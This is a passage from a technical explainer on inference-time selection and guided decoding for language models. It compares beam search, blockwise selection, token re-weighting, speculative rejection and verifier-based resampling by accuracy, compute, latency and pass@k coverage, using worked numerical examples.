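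Their results suggest that checking every step is often unnecessary. In more than half of cases, a scorer's ratings two steps apart differed by less than 1% of the score range. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a strong maths model did best when checked every three steps, with a peak accuracy about 4 percentage points higher than when checked at every step. A weaker general-purpose model did best when checked at every step. The best interval seems to depend on how far the base model can usually get without making a mistake.

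Beam search can also work without a scorer for partial answers. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that keeps the partial answers the base model is most likely to write and uses a reward model only on finished answers. This version doesn't need access to token probabilities either, because it samples N next tokens for each beam and estimates each token's probability from how often it appears.

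These estimates can overstate the probability of an unlikely token that happens to be sampled, and enough such tokens can push the right continuation out of the beam. Suppose the right token has probability 1/C at every position. He et al. prove that in some cases, even with C²/16 samples per beam, the search loses the right answer at least half the time. With C = 100, that is 625 samples for every token in every beam. If the search discards tokens whose estimated probability is below a cut-off, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to C instead of C².

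This improvement is guaranteed only if, at every length, the opening of the right answer is more probable than any other opening. That is a demanding condition, because it means the right answer must already be the base model's most probable completion. If the base model's most probable opening for the pen question is "Each pen costs £2", the guarantee does not apply.

### Blockwise selection

Blockwise selection applies best-of-n to short pieces of text. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, describe this procedure:

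1. From the text so far, sample K continuations of B tokens each.
2. Score each continuation, together with the text before it, using a prefix scorer.
3. Add the continuation with the highest score to the text and discard the others.
4. Repeat until the chosen continuation ends the answer.

With K = 4, the program would keep only opening A from the pen example. It follows a single answer throughout, so it has no other beam to continue if A turns out badly.

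Repeated choices add up to strong selection, even when K is small. Mudgal and colleagues give an upper bound on the KL divergence, which is the best-of-K formula multiplied by the number of blocks:

KL ≤ (ln K − (K − 1)/K) × number of blocks

A 256-token answer written in blocks of 32 tokens requires eight choices. With K = 4, the bound on divergence is 8 × 0.64 = 5.1 nats, about the same as for best-of-440. The actual divergence may be lower in both cases, but a developer shouldn't assume that K = 4 keeps the output as close to the original model as best-of-4 does.

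Shorter blocks require more choices, each based on less new text. Mudgal and colleagues found that shorter blocks generally worsened the tradeoff between quality and KL divergence. They did not try blocks longer than 32 tokens because the efficiency advantage over best-of-n would have disappeared. Blocks can also vary in length, as in cascade reward sampling, which ends a block where the base model is uncertain about the next token.

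The number of candidates can also vary from block to block. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of samples among the blocks. For example, twelve samples over four blocks could be split evenly as 3, 3, 3 and 3, or weighted towards the start as 6, 3, 2 and 1. On tests of harmlessness, positive sentiment and school maths, taking more samples at the start worked better than an even split, which worked better than taking more at the end.

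This makes sense for harmlessness, since the first sentence often settles whether the answer will help with a dangerous request. Quamar and colleagues note that other tasks may need a different split. In a story, for example, a late plot twist may matter more than the opening. They also applied the schedules to a blockwise beam search, where the number of surviving beams shrinks as the answer gets longer.

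### Token re-weighting

Token re-weighting changes the probabilities from which the program draws each token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule that many of these methods share:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(w × score of the text with this token added)

The weight w sets how strongly the scorer influences decoding, and w = 0 leaves the base model unchanged. The methods differ mainly in what the score measures and how developers train the scorer.

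#### FUDGE

FUDGE, the 2021 method that multiplies the base model's token probabilities by a classifier's predictions, follows from Bayes' rule. If a is the property the finished text should have, then

P(token | text so far, a) ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(a | text so far and token)

The base model supplies the first factor on the right and the classifier estimates the second. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein used every prefix of each text as a separate example, labelled by whether the finished text had the property.

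Predicting the finished text lets the method choose earlier words to suit a later requirement. In one test, it had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "fear". It wrote "pretty" after the seventh syllable, which left room to end the line with "clear". Yang and Klein used separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, and added their log-probabilities. The method met all three requirements for 44% of 154 opening lines. The base model alone never did, and a fine-tuned version did for 21%.

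#### ARGS

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, avoided training a special prefix scorer. They took an ordinary reward model, trained on comparisons of finished answers, and applied it to unfinished text. For each of the k most likely next tokens, the program calculates

score = base model's output for the token + w × reward for the text with the token added

It then either takes the highest-scoring token or samples from the k tokens, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. For their main model, Khanov and colleagues used k = 10 and w = 1.5.

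ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% compared with greedy decoding. The same reward model guided the text and measured the result, so this figure alone doesn't show that the answers were better. In a more independent test, GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. The average reward rose with the weight w up to a point, then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspected that a high weight favours tokens with an immediate reward at the expense of the answer as a whole.

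More recent methods also limit the choice to tokens with high probability under the base model. *SyRuP* (2026), which is meant to make models follow their system prompts more closely, does this to keep the text fluent and to avoid scoring the whole vocabulary. Unlike ARGS, it trains a scorer specifically to rate individual tokens.

#### Controlled decoding

Controlled decoding uses continuation value as its score. Mudgal and colleagues define the value function V* as the expected final reward if the base model writes the rest of the answer:

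V*(text so far) = E[r(finished answer)]

Here r is the reward for the finished answer, and the average is over all the ways the base model might continue. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, V* is the probability that the answer will be correct. The sampling rule is

q(token) ∝ p(token) × exp(λ × V*(text so far and token))

where p is the base model's probability and q the new one. This rule gives the best trade-off between a higher expected reward and a small KL divergence for each token. To see why, consider choosing q to maximise

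λ Σ q(token) V*(text so far and token) − Σ q(token) ln(q(token)/p(token))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another brings no gain, so λV* − ln(q/p) must be the same for every token. Solving for q gives the sampling rule.

Suppose the base model is about to write the first word of its answer to the pen question. The table uses invented values for three possible words.

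| First word | Base probability | V* | exp(2V*) | New probability, λ = 2 | New probability, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Twelve | 0.30 | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Half | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.65 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

For "Twelve" at λ = 2, the calculation is

(0.30 × 4.95) / (0.50 × 1.22 + 0.30 × 4.95 + 0.20 × 1.65) = 0.61

The base model is most likely to start with "Each", but re-weighting makes "Twelve" the most likely first word. If the base model writes everything after the first word, re-weighting raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.34 to 0.55. At λ = 5 the chance rises to 0.75, while the KL divergence for this one choice increases from 0.21 to 0.85 nats. FUDGE would multiply the base probabilities by the predicted chance of success itself, which would give "Twelve" a probability of 0.71.

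In practice, nobody knows V* exactly, so a prefix scorer has to learn to estimate it. Mudgal and colleagues trained theirs in two ways.

The simpler way, called CD-FUDGE, is to train on finished answers. The base model writes a completion, a reward model scores it, and that reward becomes the target for every opening of the completion. Training minimises the squared difference between prediction and target. In the pen example, the targets for openings that begin with "Twelve" would be 1 about 80% of the time and 0 otherwise, so the best prediction is 0.80. Individual targets are noisy because each comes from a single completion.

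CD-Q, their own method, uses the fact that the value of an opening is the average value of the openings one token longer, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The target is this average, calculated from the scorer's current predictions. At the end of an answer, the target is the actual reward. In the pen example, the target before the first word would be

0.50 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.34

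CD-Q can learn from answers that the base model did not write, but training needs the base model's token probabilities to calculate the targets.

The same scorers also work for blockwise selection. In an experiment that rewarded longer responses, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's, and Mudgal and colleagues suspected that this noise made it worse at choosing blocks. For helpful and harmless dialogue, both scorers improved results substantially with blockwise selection but only slightly with token re-weighting. A scorer that is too inaccurate to guide every token may therefore still be useful for choosing between longer pieces of text.

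Mudgal and colleagues' CD-Q scorer continued to work well when they replaced the base model with other versions of PaLM 2, even though V* depends on the base model. These models all came from the same family, so the result may not hold for a very different base model. They could also combine a scorer for helpfulness with one for length and change the balance between them without retraining either.

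### What each method needs and what it offers in return

Best-of-n needs only finished completions and a scorer that can rank them. The other methods need more access to the base model, a different kind of scorer, or both.

| Method | Access to the base model | What the scorer must do | When the user can start reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Finished completions | Rank finished answers to one prompt | After all n completions and their scores are ready |
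| Threshold filter | Finished completions | Give finished answers scores with a fixed meaning | After the first accepted completion |
| Step-level beam search | Pausing after each step and resuming from a chosen beam | Rate unfinished answers at the end of a step | After the search finishes |
| Blockwise selection | Pausing after B tokens and resuming from the chosen text | Rate unfinished answers at any point | After the first chosen block |
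| Token re-weighting | Probabilities for the possible next tokens | Rate the text with each possible token added | After the first token |

Best-of-n and threshold filters can work with a service that returns only finished text, but token re-weighting cannot. FUDGE, for example, needs the base model's output probabilities but not its internal weights. The classifier and the base model must also divide text into tokens in the same way, which limits the choice of replacement models.

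Blockwise selection and token re-weighting allow streaming, where the user sees the answer as the program writes it. Mudgal and colleagues point out that blockwise selection delays the text by only one block, while best-of-n has to finish every candidate first. That wait could be unacceptable for a long essay. They also found that blockwise selection could reach similar rewards with fewer candidates. The disadvantage of streaming is that the program can't replace a paragraph the user has already read.

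Checking unfinished text also lets a program stop bad answers early. In speculative rejection, the program starts a batch of completions as in best-of-n but drops the weakest before they finish. Safety systems can use the same idea on a single answer. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) rates each new token as the base model writes it and ends the answer once the number of harmful tokens reaches a set limit. Its training data consists of 29,000 prompt-response pairs with labels for individual tokens.

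*Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, a monitor that predicts how harmful the likely continuations of a partial response are, much as a value function predicts the final reward. This lets it act before harmful tokens appear rather than only afterwards. In tests on streamed text, it intervened on time more often and missed fewer unsafe responses than a comparable system that looked for the point where the text became unsafe. It reads only the text, so a developer can use it without access to the base model's token probabilities.

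## What each method costs

The cost of a selection method includes its computation, its memory use and the time the user waits. A method that needs more computation can still finish sooner, because a graphics processor (GPU) can work on many candidates at once.

### Counting the arithmetic

For each token that a language model reads or writes, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so

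operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) uses this approximation for generation. It works equally well for a scorer built from a language model, using the scorer's parameter count and the number of tokens it reads. It leaves out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which is small for short texts but grows with length.

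Programs that run language models store the model's intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. With this store, called a key-value cache, the model has to process only the newest token at each step. All the completions in best-of-n begin with the same prompt, so the model needs to process the prompt only once.

In this example, the base model and the scorer each have 8 billion parameters, the prompt is 200 tokens long and each answer is 500. Either model uses 16 billion operations per token, so generating one answer without scoring it takes 700 × 16 billion = 11 trillion operations. For best-of-16, the base model processes the prompt once and generates 16 answers, which is 200 + 16 × 500 = 8,200 tokens and 131 trillion operations. Scoring those tokens takes another 131 trillion, bringing the total to 262 trillion, about 23 times as many as for the single answer. If both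 models processed the prompt again for every answer, the total would be 358 trillion.

Now suppose token re-weighting scores ten candidate tokens at each of the 500 steps. The base model writes only one answer, but the program calls the scorer 5,000 times instead of 16. If the scorer has a cache, it processes one new token per call, and scoring takes (200 + 5,000) × 16 billion = 83 trillion operations. Generation brings the total to 94 trillion, well below best-of-16. Without a cache, the scorer processes the prompt and the answer so far again for every candidate. This takes 2.25 million tokens and 36,000 trillion operations, 137 times as many as best-of-16.

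The table also includes blockwise selection with four candidates per block of 32 tokens. Totals are in trillions of operations, and the base model uses its cache throughout. The settings are not matched for answer quality.

| Method | Scorer calls | Total, scorer with cache | Total, scorer without cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no scorer | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 262 | 310 |
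| Blockwise selection, K = 4 | 64 | 70 | 518 |
| Token re-weighting, ten candidates | 5,000 | 94 | 36,000 |

Caching the scorer's results saves little compute in best-of-n, but filtering is efficient only with it. Caching requires a scorer that reads from left to right, so that later tokens don't change the results for earlier ones. The program must also keep those results between calls, which is often impossible when the scorer runs as a separate service that takes a text and returns a number.

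A judge that writes out its reasoning takes more compute than a scorer that outputs only a number. If an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote 1,000 tokens about each of the 16 answers, it would add 256 trillion operations and roughly double the total for best-of-16.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts the passes through each model needed to produce a 128-token answer. Best-of-20 took 2,560 passes through the base model and 20 through the scorer. ARGS, the token re-weighting method that uses an ordinary reward model, took 128 passes through the base model and 5,120 through the scorer. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, 100 answers took 235 minutes with best-of-20 and 239 minutes with ARGS, so in this case the extra scoring took about as much time as ARGS saved on the base model.

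### Waiting time, memory and streaming

To write one more token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory and then do the arithmetic for every completion in the batch. These two jobs overlap, so the time per step is roughly the longer of the two:

time per step ≈ max(bytes of weights / memory speed, 2 × parameters × completions / arithmetic speed)

When a GPU generates few completions at once, reading the model's weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity sits idle. More completions can use that capacity with little extra waiting. For weights stored in 16 bits, Galanti and colleagues calculate that the two times become equal at about 153 completions on Nvidia's A100 and 295 on its H100. Other users' completions count towards these totals, so twenty users who each request best-of-16 make a batch of 320, which exceeds both.

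The table gives the shortest possible times for the methods in the earlier example, assuming a GPU that can read 3 trillion bytes and do 900 trillion operations per second. Each step takes at least 5.3 milliseconds because the GPU has to read all 16 billion bytes of the 8-billion-parameter model's weights.

| Method | First text reaches the user | Answer finished |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no scorer | 0.01 s | 2.7 s |
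| Best-of-16 | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Blockwise selection, K = 4, cached | 0.18 s | 2.8 s |
| Token re-weighting, cached | 0.01 s | 5.3 s |
| Token re-weighting, uncached | 0.04 s | 43 s |

Best-of-16 takes 23 times as much arithmetic as a single answer but finishes only about 5% later. The user sees no text until it finishes, whereas blockwise selection shows its first text after 0.18 seconds. Token re-weighting takes about twice as long as a single answer, even with a cache, because the base model and the scorer have to run one after the other at every token.

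Real systems are slower than these minimums. When Galanti and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter code model on a B200, another Nvidia GPU, four attempts took 1.35 times as long as one, and eight took 1.73 times as long. Answers also vary in length, and a batch lasts as long as its longest answer. If 15 answers end at 500 tokens and one runs to 1,500, best-of-16 takes three times as long to generate as it would if all 16 ended at 500.

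A threshold filter that samples one answer at a time uses little memory but can be slow if it rejects most answers. Sampling several at once can shorten the wait but may produce answers that go unused.

Memory limits how many completions can run together, because the key-value cache grows with every token. For Llama 3 8B, each token takes up about 0.13 megabytes. The 8,200 tokens of best-of-16 therefore need 1.1 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights, but the cache outgrows the weights when n is in the hundreds. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, could run at most 120 completions at once on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Best-of-480 needed either four such GPUs or four batches in a row on one GPU, which would take four times as long.

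### Why length can make best-of-n expensive

When an answer's quality is an average over many independent parts, best-of-n needs far more samples for long answers than for short ones. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves this for a simple model. An answer has m parts, each with its own reward between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of those rewards. If the expected score is μ, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one answer beats it by ε:

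P(score ≥ μ + ε) ≤ e^(−2mε²)

The chance that any of n answers does so is at most n times as large. To have an even chance of success, best-of-n therefore needs

n ≥ ½ e^(2mε²)

For a fixed gain ε, this number grows exponentially with m.

This is because good and bad luck average out over a long answer. Suppose each part is good with probability one half, like a coin toss, and the user wants at least 60% of the parts to be good.

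| Parts in the answer | Chance that one answer reaches 60% | Answers needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.8% | 35 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000014% | 7 billion |

Selecting part by part avoids the problem. If the program samples two versions of each part and keeps the better one, a part is bad only when both versions are bad. On average, 75% of the parts are good, whether there are ten or 1,000. Sampling each part twice doubles the text the base model writes and requires two scores for every part.

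Selecting block by block falls between the two methods in the number of samples it needs. With 100 parts per block, choosing the best of about 27 versions of each block gives an average of 60%, however many blocks there are. In experiments on real text, Mudgal and colleagues' blockwise selection with K = 6 was competitive with best-of-50, which also suggests that choosing by block can save samples.

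*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* acknowledges that the model's assumptions are unrealistic for language. The parts of a real answer depend on one another, and the total reward is rarely the sum of rewards for each part. In a long proof, for example, the choice of approach may determine whether everything after it works. If the base model chooses a workable approach a third of the time, three samples are enough on average, however long the proof is. The calculation also assumes that the scorer can judge each part correctly without seeing the rest.

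The exponential result is therefore most relevant to answers with many loosely connected parts, such as a long list of facts. Even there, it concerns a fixed gain in the average, which is demanding because longer answers need more additional good parts. Going from 50% to 60% good parts takes 10 more in an answer with 100 parts and 100 more in an answer with 1,000.

### Stopping weak candidates early

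Sun and colleagues designed speculative rejection around the GPU's memory, most of which is empty at the start of generation because the completions are still short. Their program works as follows:

1. Start as many completions as the GPU can hold in the early stages, which can be thousands.
2. Generate until the memory is nearly full.
3. Score all the unfinished completions and drop a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half.
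4. Continue with the rest, and repeat steps 2 and 3 whenever the memory fills up again.
5. Return the finished completion with the highest score.

Suppose the program in the earlier example starts 16 completions, keeps the best eight after 100 tokens and the best four after 250, and finishes those four at 500 tokens. The base model writes 16 × 100 + 8 × 150 + 4 × 250 = 3,800 tokens, instead of the 8,000 needed to finish all 16. If both models use caches, the total falls from 262 to 128 trillion operations.

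Filtering during decoding relies on early scores predicting final ones. For one prompt, Sun and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. A perfectly placed early cut-off would have saved about 85% of the tokens and still kept the best answer. In practice, the right cut-off is unknown during decoding, so filtering may drop the best answer.

In the main speculative rejection experiment, one GPU running the method with Llama-3-8B reached a reward that best-of-n would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match in a similar time, with n between 1,920 and 3,840. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned version of the model because its shorter answers left fewer chances to drop candidates. With n = 16, all the candidates fit on one GPU, so speculative rejection reduces the amount of arithmetic but not the number of GPUs.

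Sun and colleagues also used GPT-4-Turbo to compare answers from speculative rejection and best-of-3,840 with answers from best-of-120. For Llama-3-8B, speculative rejection had a win rate of 73.6%, compared with 59.2% for best-of-3,840. For Mistral-7B, the win rates were 69.4% for speculative rejection and 76.1% for best-of-3,840. Part of the reported speed advantage may come from software, since they ran best-of-n with a standard library function and speculative rejection with their own optimised system.

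### Redoing one segment at a time

Cascade reward sampling applies a threshold filter to short segments, so a rejection discards only the latest segment instead of the whole answer. Suppose an answer has ten segments, each acceptable with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All ten are acceptable 11% of the time, so filtering whole answers requires generating 9.3 answers on average. Redoing only the rejected segments reduces this to the equivalent of 1.25 answers.

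The program ends a segment when the base model's next-token prediction becomes uncertain, or the segment reaches a set length, such as 32 tokens. Li and colleagues split the text at points of uncertainty because uncertainty tends to rise at the start of a new idea, so the text before it is likely to be a complete thought. They found an ordinary reward model was more accurate on these segments than on segments of fixed length.

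The scorer then rates the whole text so far. If its score r is at or above the current threshold τ, the program keeps the segment. Otherwise it keeps the segment with probability

e^((r − τ)/β)

where a smaller β makes the filter stricter. The threshold rises as the answer gets longer, because longer openings tend to score higher. It starts slightly above the prompt's own score and rises towards a target that the developer sets. A higher target means more rejected segments and a higher cost.

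With the Llama model, filtering during decoding took 833 passes through the base model and 39 through the scorer per answer, compared with 2,560 and 20 for best-of-20. The time for 100 answers fell 68%, from 235 minutes to 76. With Mistral-7B it fell from 237 minutes to 48. GPT-4 also rated the filtered answers slightly higher for helpfulness, at 6.28 against 5.80 with Llama and 7.65 against 7.45 with Mistral. TreeBoN, a tree search that also scores unfinished text, came closer to the filtering method's speed than best-of-20 did, taking 96 minutes with Llama.

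These times probably don't show how long a user would wait on a well-run system. Both cascade reward sampling and best-of-20 take about 0.055 seconds per base-model pass, which is what we would expect if best-of-20 generated its samples one after another. If the 20 samples ran in parallel, best-of-20 would need only 128 sequential steps. Cascade reward sampling can't start a segment until it has accepted the previous one, and Li and colleagues list running it efficiently in batches as an open problem. Cascade reward sampling does less computation, but best-of-n may still return an answer sooner when there is spare GPU capacity.

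### Sampling more only after a rejection

Best-of-n spends as much on an easy prompt as on a hard one. A program can instead sample a few answers and continue only if the verifier rejects them all. (It can also choose n in advance from the quality it expects.)

*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduces an 8-billion-parameter verifier trained to read two solutions together, write out its reasoning and rate each solution from 0 to 10. The program starts with two solutions and generates more only if the verifier judges both wrong. It stops when the verifier accepts a solution or when it has generated k solutions.

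Stopping at the first accepted answer saves more when the verifier accepts answers more often. With a limit of 16, the program generates an average of 1.7 answers if each has a 60% chance of acceptance, and 8.2 if each has a 10% chance.

Garg and colleagues sampled answers one at a time until a verifier accepted one, and compared this with a majority vote over k answers. Their method was more accurate when k was small and about equally accurate when k was large, and it used as little as a third of the tokens. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, with answers from Qwen3-32B, it reached 77% accuracy with 75% of the tokens. The verifier has to judge individual answers correctly as well as rank them, because one wrong acceptance ends the search. Retries also run one after another, so hard prompts take longer than they would with parallel sampling. A full comparison should also count the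 tokens in the verifier's reasoning.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that when code models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters produced a failed answer, sampling again from the original prompt worked better than showing them the answer and asking for a repair. Resampling also keeps the prompt short and allows the cache to be reused. In these experiments, a program failed if its output differed from that of a reference solution. This check is a more reliable signal than a learned verifier can give.

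A rejection can also trigger a switch to a larger model. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model drafted 16 versions of each reasoning step. A process reward model scored the drafts, and a 7-billion-parameter model computed its own probability of writing each one. The program drew one draft at random, favouring those with high combined scores. If that draft's score was below a cut-off, the larger model wrote 16 versions of its own.

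The program kept the small model's draft 91% of the time. Each step took 0.88 seconds, 23% less than the 1.14 seconds it took when the larger model wrote every draft. But the answers had more steps, 13.9 on average instead of 11.8, so each answer took only about 9% less time. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 51.1%, compared with 49.0% for the small model alone and 52.6% for the larger one.

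### Cheaper scorers

In best-of-16, a scorer as large as the base model accounts for half the arithmetic, so even a scorer that needed no compute would only halve the total. In token re-weighting with ten candidates, the scorer accounts for almost 90% of the arithmetic even with a cache, so a smaller scorer would reduce the total by a larger share in filtering than in best-of-16.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a scorer that reads the text so far and, in one call, outputs a separate score for every possible next token, much as a language model outputs a logit for each. In the earlier example, this would cut the scorer calls from 5,000 to 500 and the total computation from 94 trillion to 22 trillion operations.

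In the tests on Reddit summaries, scorer calls per answer fell from 597 with ARGS to 53. The table gives the time for 100 summaries and the average reward from a scorer not used in generation.

| Method | Minutes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2 | 0.98 |
| ARGS | 32 | 1.46 |
| Cascade reward sampling | 17 | 1.73 |
| One call for all next tokens | 5 | 2.05 |

On a dialogue task, cascade reward sampling had a slightly higher reward than Rashid and colleagues' scorer, 1.92 against 1.80, but the difference was within the margin of error and cascade reward sampling took four times as long. The developer has to train a scorer like Rashid and colleagues' specially, because an ordinary reward model has only one output. Their study used base models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters for these tasks and did not test best-of-n.

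**Reading the base model's internal states.** While writing an answer, the base model computes hidden states, which are lists of numbers that contain some information about whether the answer is right. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained a scorer with about 2 million parameters to read these states at the end of each reasoning step. The scorer doesn't process the text again, and it takes roughly 100,000 times less arithmetic per answer than a process reward model with 7 billion parameters.

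On school maths problems, the small scorer nearly matched the large one in best-of-8, but the large one stayed ahead on harder problems, especially those from AIME. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the small scorer did at least as well as a 55-million-parameter scorer that reads text. Li and Zhu trained it on answers from the base model it would score, labelled by whether the final answer was right. For one model, accuracy on school maths was 83.4% after training on 25 problems and 86.2% after training on 500. Using the small scorer requires access to the base model's internal states, which services that return only text don't provide. The experiments covered only mathematics.

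Scorers that read text can also be much smaller than the models they replace. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model* (2026) trained small language models to judge whether code is correct without running it. These models ranked candidate programs about as well as language models 5 to 25 times larger, at a fraction of the cost.

Judges that write out their verdicts often give the same answer different scores on repeated calls, so developers average several. Calling the judge eight times for each of 16 answers takes 128 calls. Bandit algorithms, which divide a limited number of noisy trials among competing options, can reduce this by giving more calls to the answers that score best. For example, a program could call the judge twice for each answer and keep the best eight, call it twice more for each of those and keep the best four, then call it four more times for each of the last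 four. That takes 32 + 16 + 16 = 64 calls, and every finalist still gets eight. However, two unlucky scores could eliminate the best answer. The method doesn't help if the scorer always gives the same text the same score.

### A small model with several attempts

Sampling can also reduce costs by making a smaller base model good enough. In October 2026, Galanti and colleagues compared eight attempts from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model with one attempt from the 32-billion-parameter version.

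| Benchmark | 7B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt | Speed of the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0 times as fast |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2 times as fast |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9 times as fast |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3 times as fast |

Eight attempts from the smaller model take about 1.75 times as much arithmetic as one from the larger model, if the answers are equally long. They still finish sooner because the GPU reads far fewer weights at each step. The smaller model also used less energy on all four benchmarks, and its peak memory was 22 gigabytes, compared with 73 for the larger model.

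Tests, rather than a learned scorer, selected the answers. The program ran each candidate on visible tests and, among those that passed, chose the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the base model. That answer counted as correct if it passed separate hidden tests. When the model wrote its own tests, eight attempts from a compressed version of the 7B model scored 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points below the 32B model. The results therefore apply best to tasks with reliable tests, and a learned scorer that makes more mistakes would recover less of the difference.

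The advantage also depends on how many attempts the smaller model needs. On two Apple laptop chips, the 7B model needed two to four attempts to match a single answer from a 14B model and was faster and used less energy every time. A 3B model needed 16 attempts on LiveCodeBench, which made it slower than the 14B model on both chips.

*Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026) similarly compared a 7B model on one GPU with a 32B model on four, giving both the same time limit. With repeated sampling, the 7B model's Python code was closer to the reference code in all ten groups of 150 tasks. In C#, it did slightly better in six groups, equally well in two and worse in two.

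## Whether a good answer is among the samples

Coverage, the chance that at least one sampled completion is good, depends on how often the base model succeeds, how many completions the program samples, and whether one attempt influences another.

### Coverage for one prompt

Suppose each completion of a prompt is good with probability p. If the completions are independent, all n are bad with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

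coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2%, ten samples give a coverage of 18% and 100 samples give 87%. To reach 95%, the program needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3

which means 149 samples. For any small p, a 95% chance takes about 3/p samples. If p is zero, more sampling never helps.

### Coverage over many prompts

The coverage of a benchmark is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over its prompts. Because prompts differ in difficulty, coverage grows much more slowly with n than it would if every prompt had the average success rate. The table compares two invented benchmarks on which a single answer is right 13.9% of the time. In one, every prompt has that success rate. The other has equal numbers of prompts with success rates of 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05%.

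| Samples per prompt | Coverage, equal difficulty | Coverage, unequal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 78% | 36% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 61% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 85% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

On the unequal benchmark, drawing ten times as many samples makes it likely that they include a good answer for roughly one more group of prompts. The easy prompts soon have good answers among their samples, so further gains have to come from prompts the base model rarely solves.

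Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show how this produces a power law. The simplest case is a benchmark where every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally common. The share of prompts with no good answer among n samples is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

so halving the share of missed prompts takes about twice as many samples. If every prompt had p = 0.5, one more sample would halve it. More generally, when success rates follow a beta distribution, the missed share falls in proportion to n^(−α), where α is small if many prompts have success rates near zero. With α = 0.5, each halving takes four times as many samples.

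Coverage may also stop short of 100% because the base model never answers some prompts correctly. On the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Sunkaraneni and colleagues raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2% by going from eight attempts to 16. Of the tasks their system failed with eight attempts, 89% had no correct patch among the eight, so better selection could have solved only the other 11%. This plateau doesn't prove that the model can't solve the remaining tasks, since its success rates on them may just be very low.

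### Estimating coverage from samples

Researchers usually call measured coverage pass@k, where k is the number of samples. Sampling exactly k answers per prompt gives a noisy estimate, because each prompt contributes only a yes or a no. The standard method samples a larger number N, counts the correct answers C, and calculates

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

averaged over prompts. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. For example, with N = 10, C = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups, of which 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 78%.

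Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the earlier formula would give a coverage of 67%, but that shortcut underestimates coverage on average. The estimate based on groups is unbiased, but it can't be used for more samples than the researcher has drawn.

### Coverage can rise while selection stalls

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Coverage kept rising with more samples on most tasks, even for weak models. For the small model Gemma-2B, coverage of a set of competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which may have seen less code in training, were exceptions and solved none of the programming problems.

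For tasks with automatic tests, higher coverage directly increases the number of problems solved. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, where no such check was available, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the voting or reward-model method that improved most went from solving 40.50% of the problems to 41.41%.

In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) found the same pattern with a verifier trained for the task. They sampled solutions to 441 hard geometry problems from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Doubling the samples from eight to 16 raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93%, but the accuracy of a score-weighted vote rose only from 37.87% to 37.99%.

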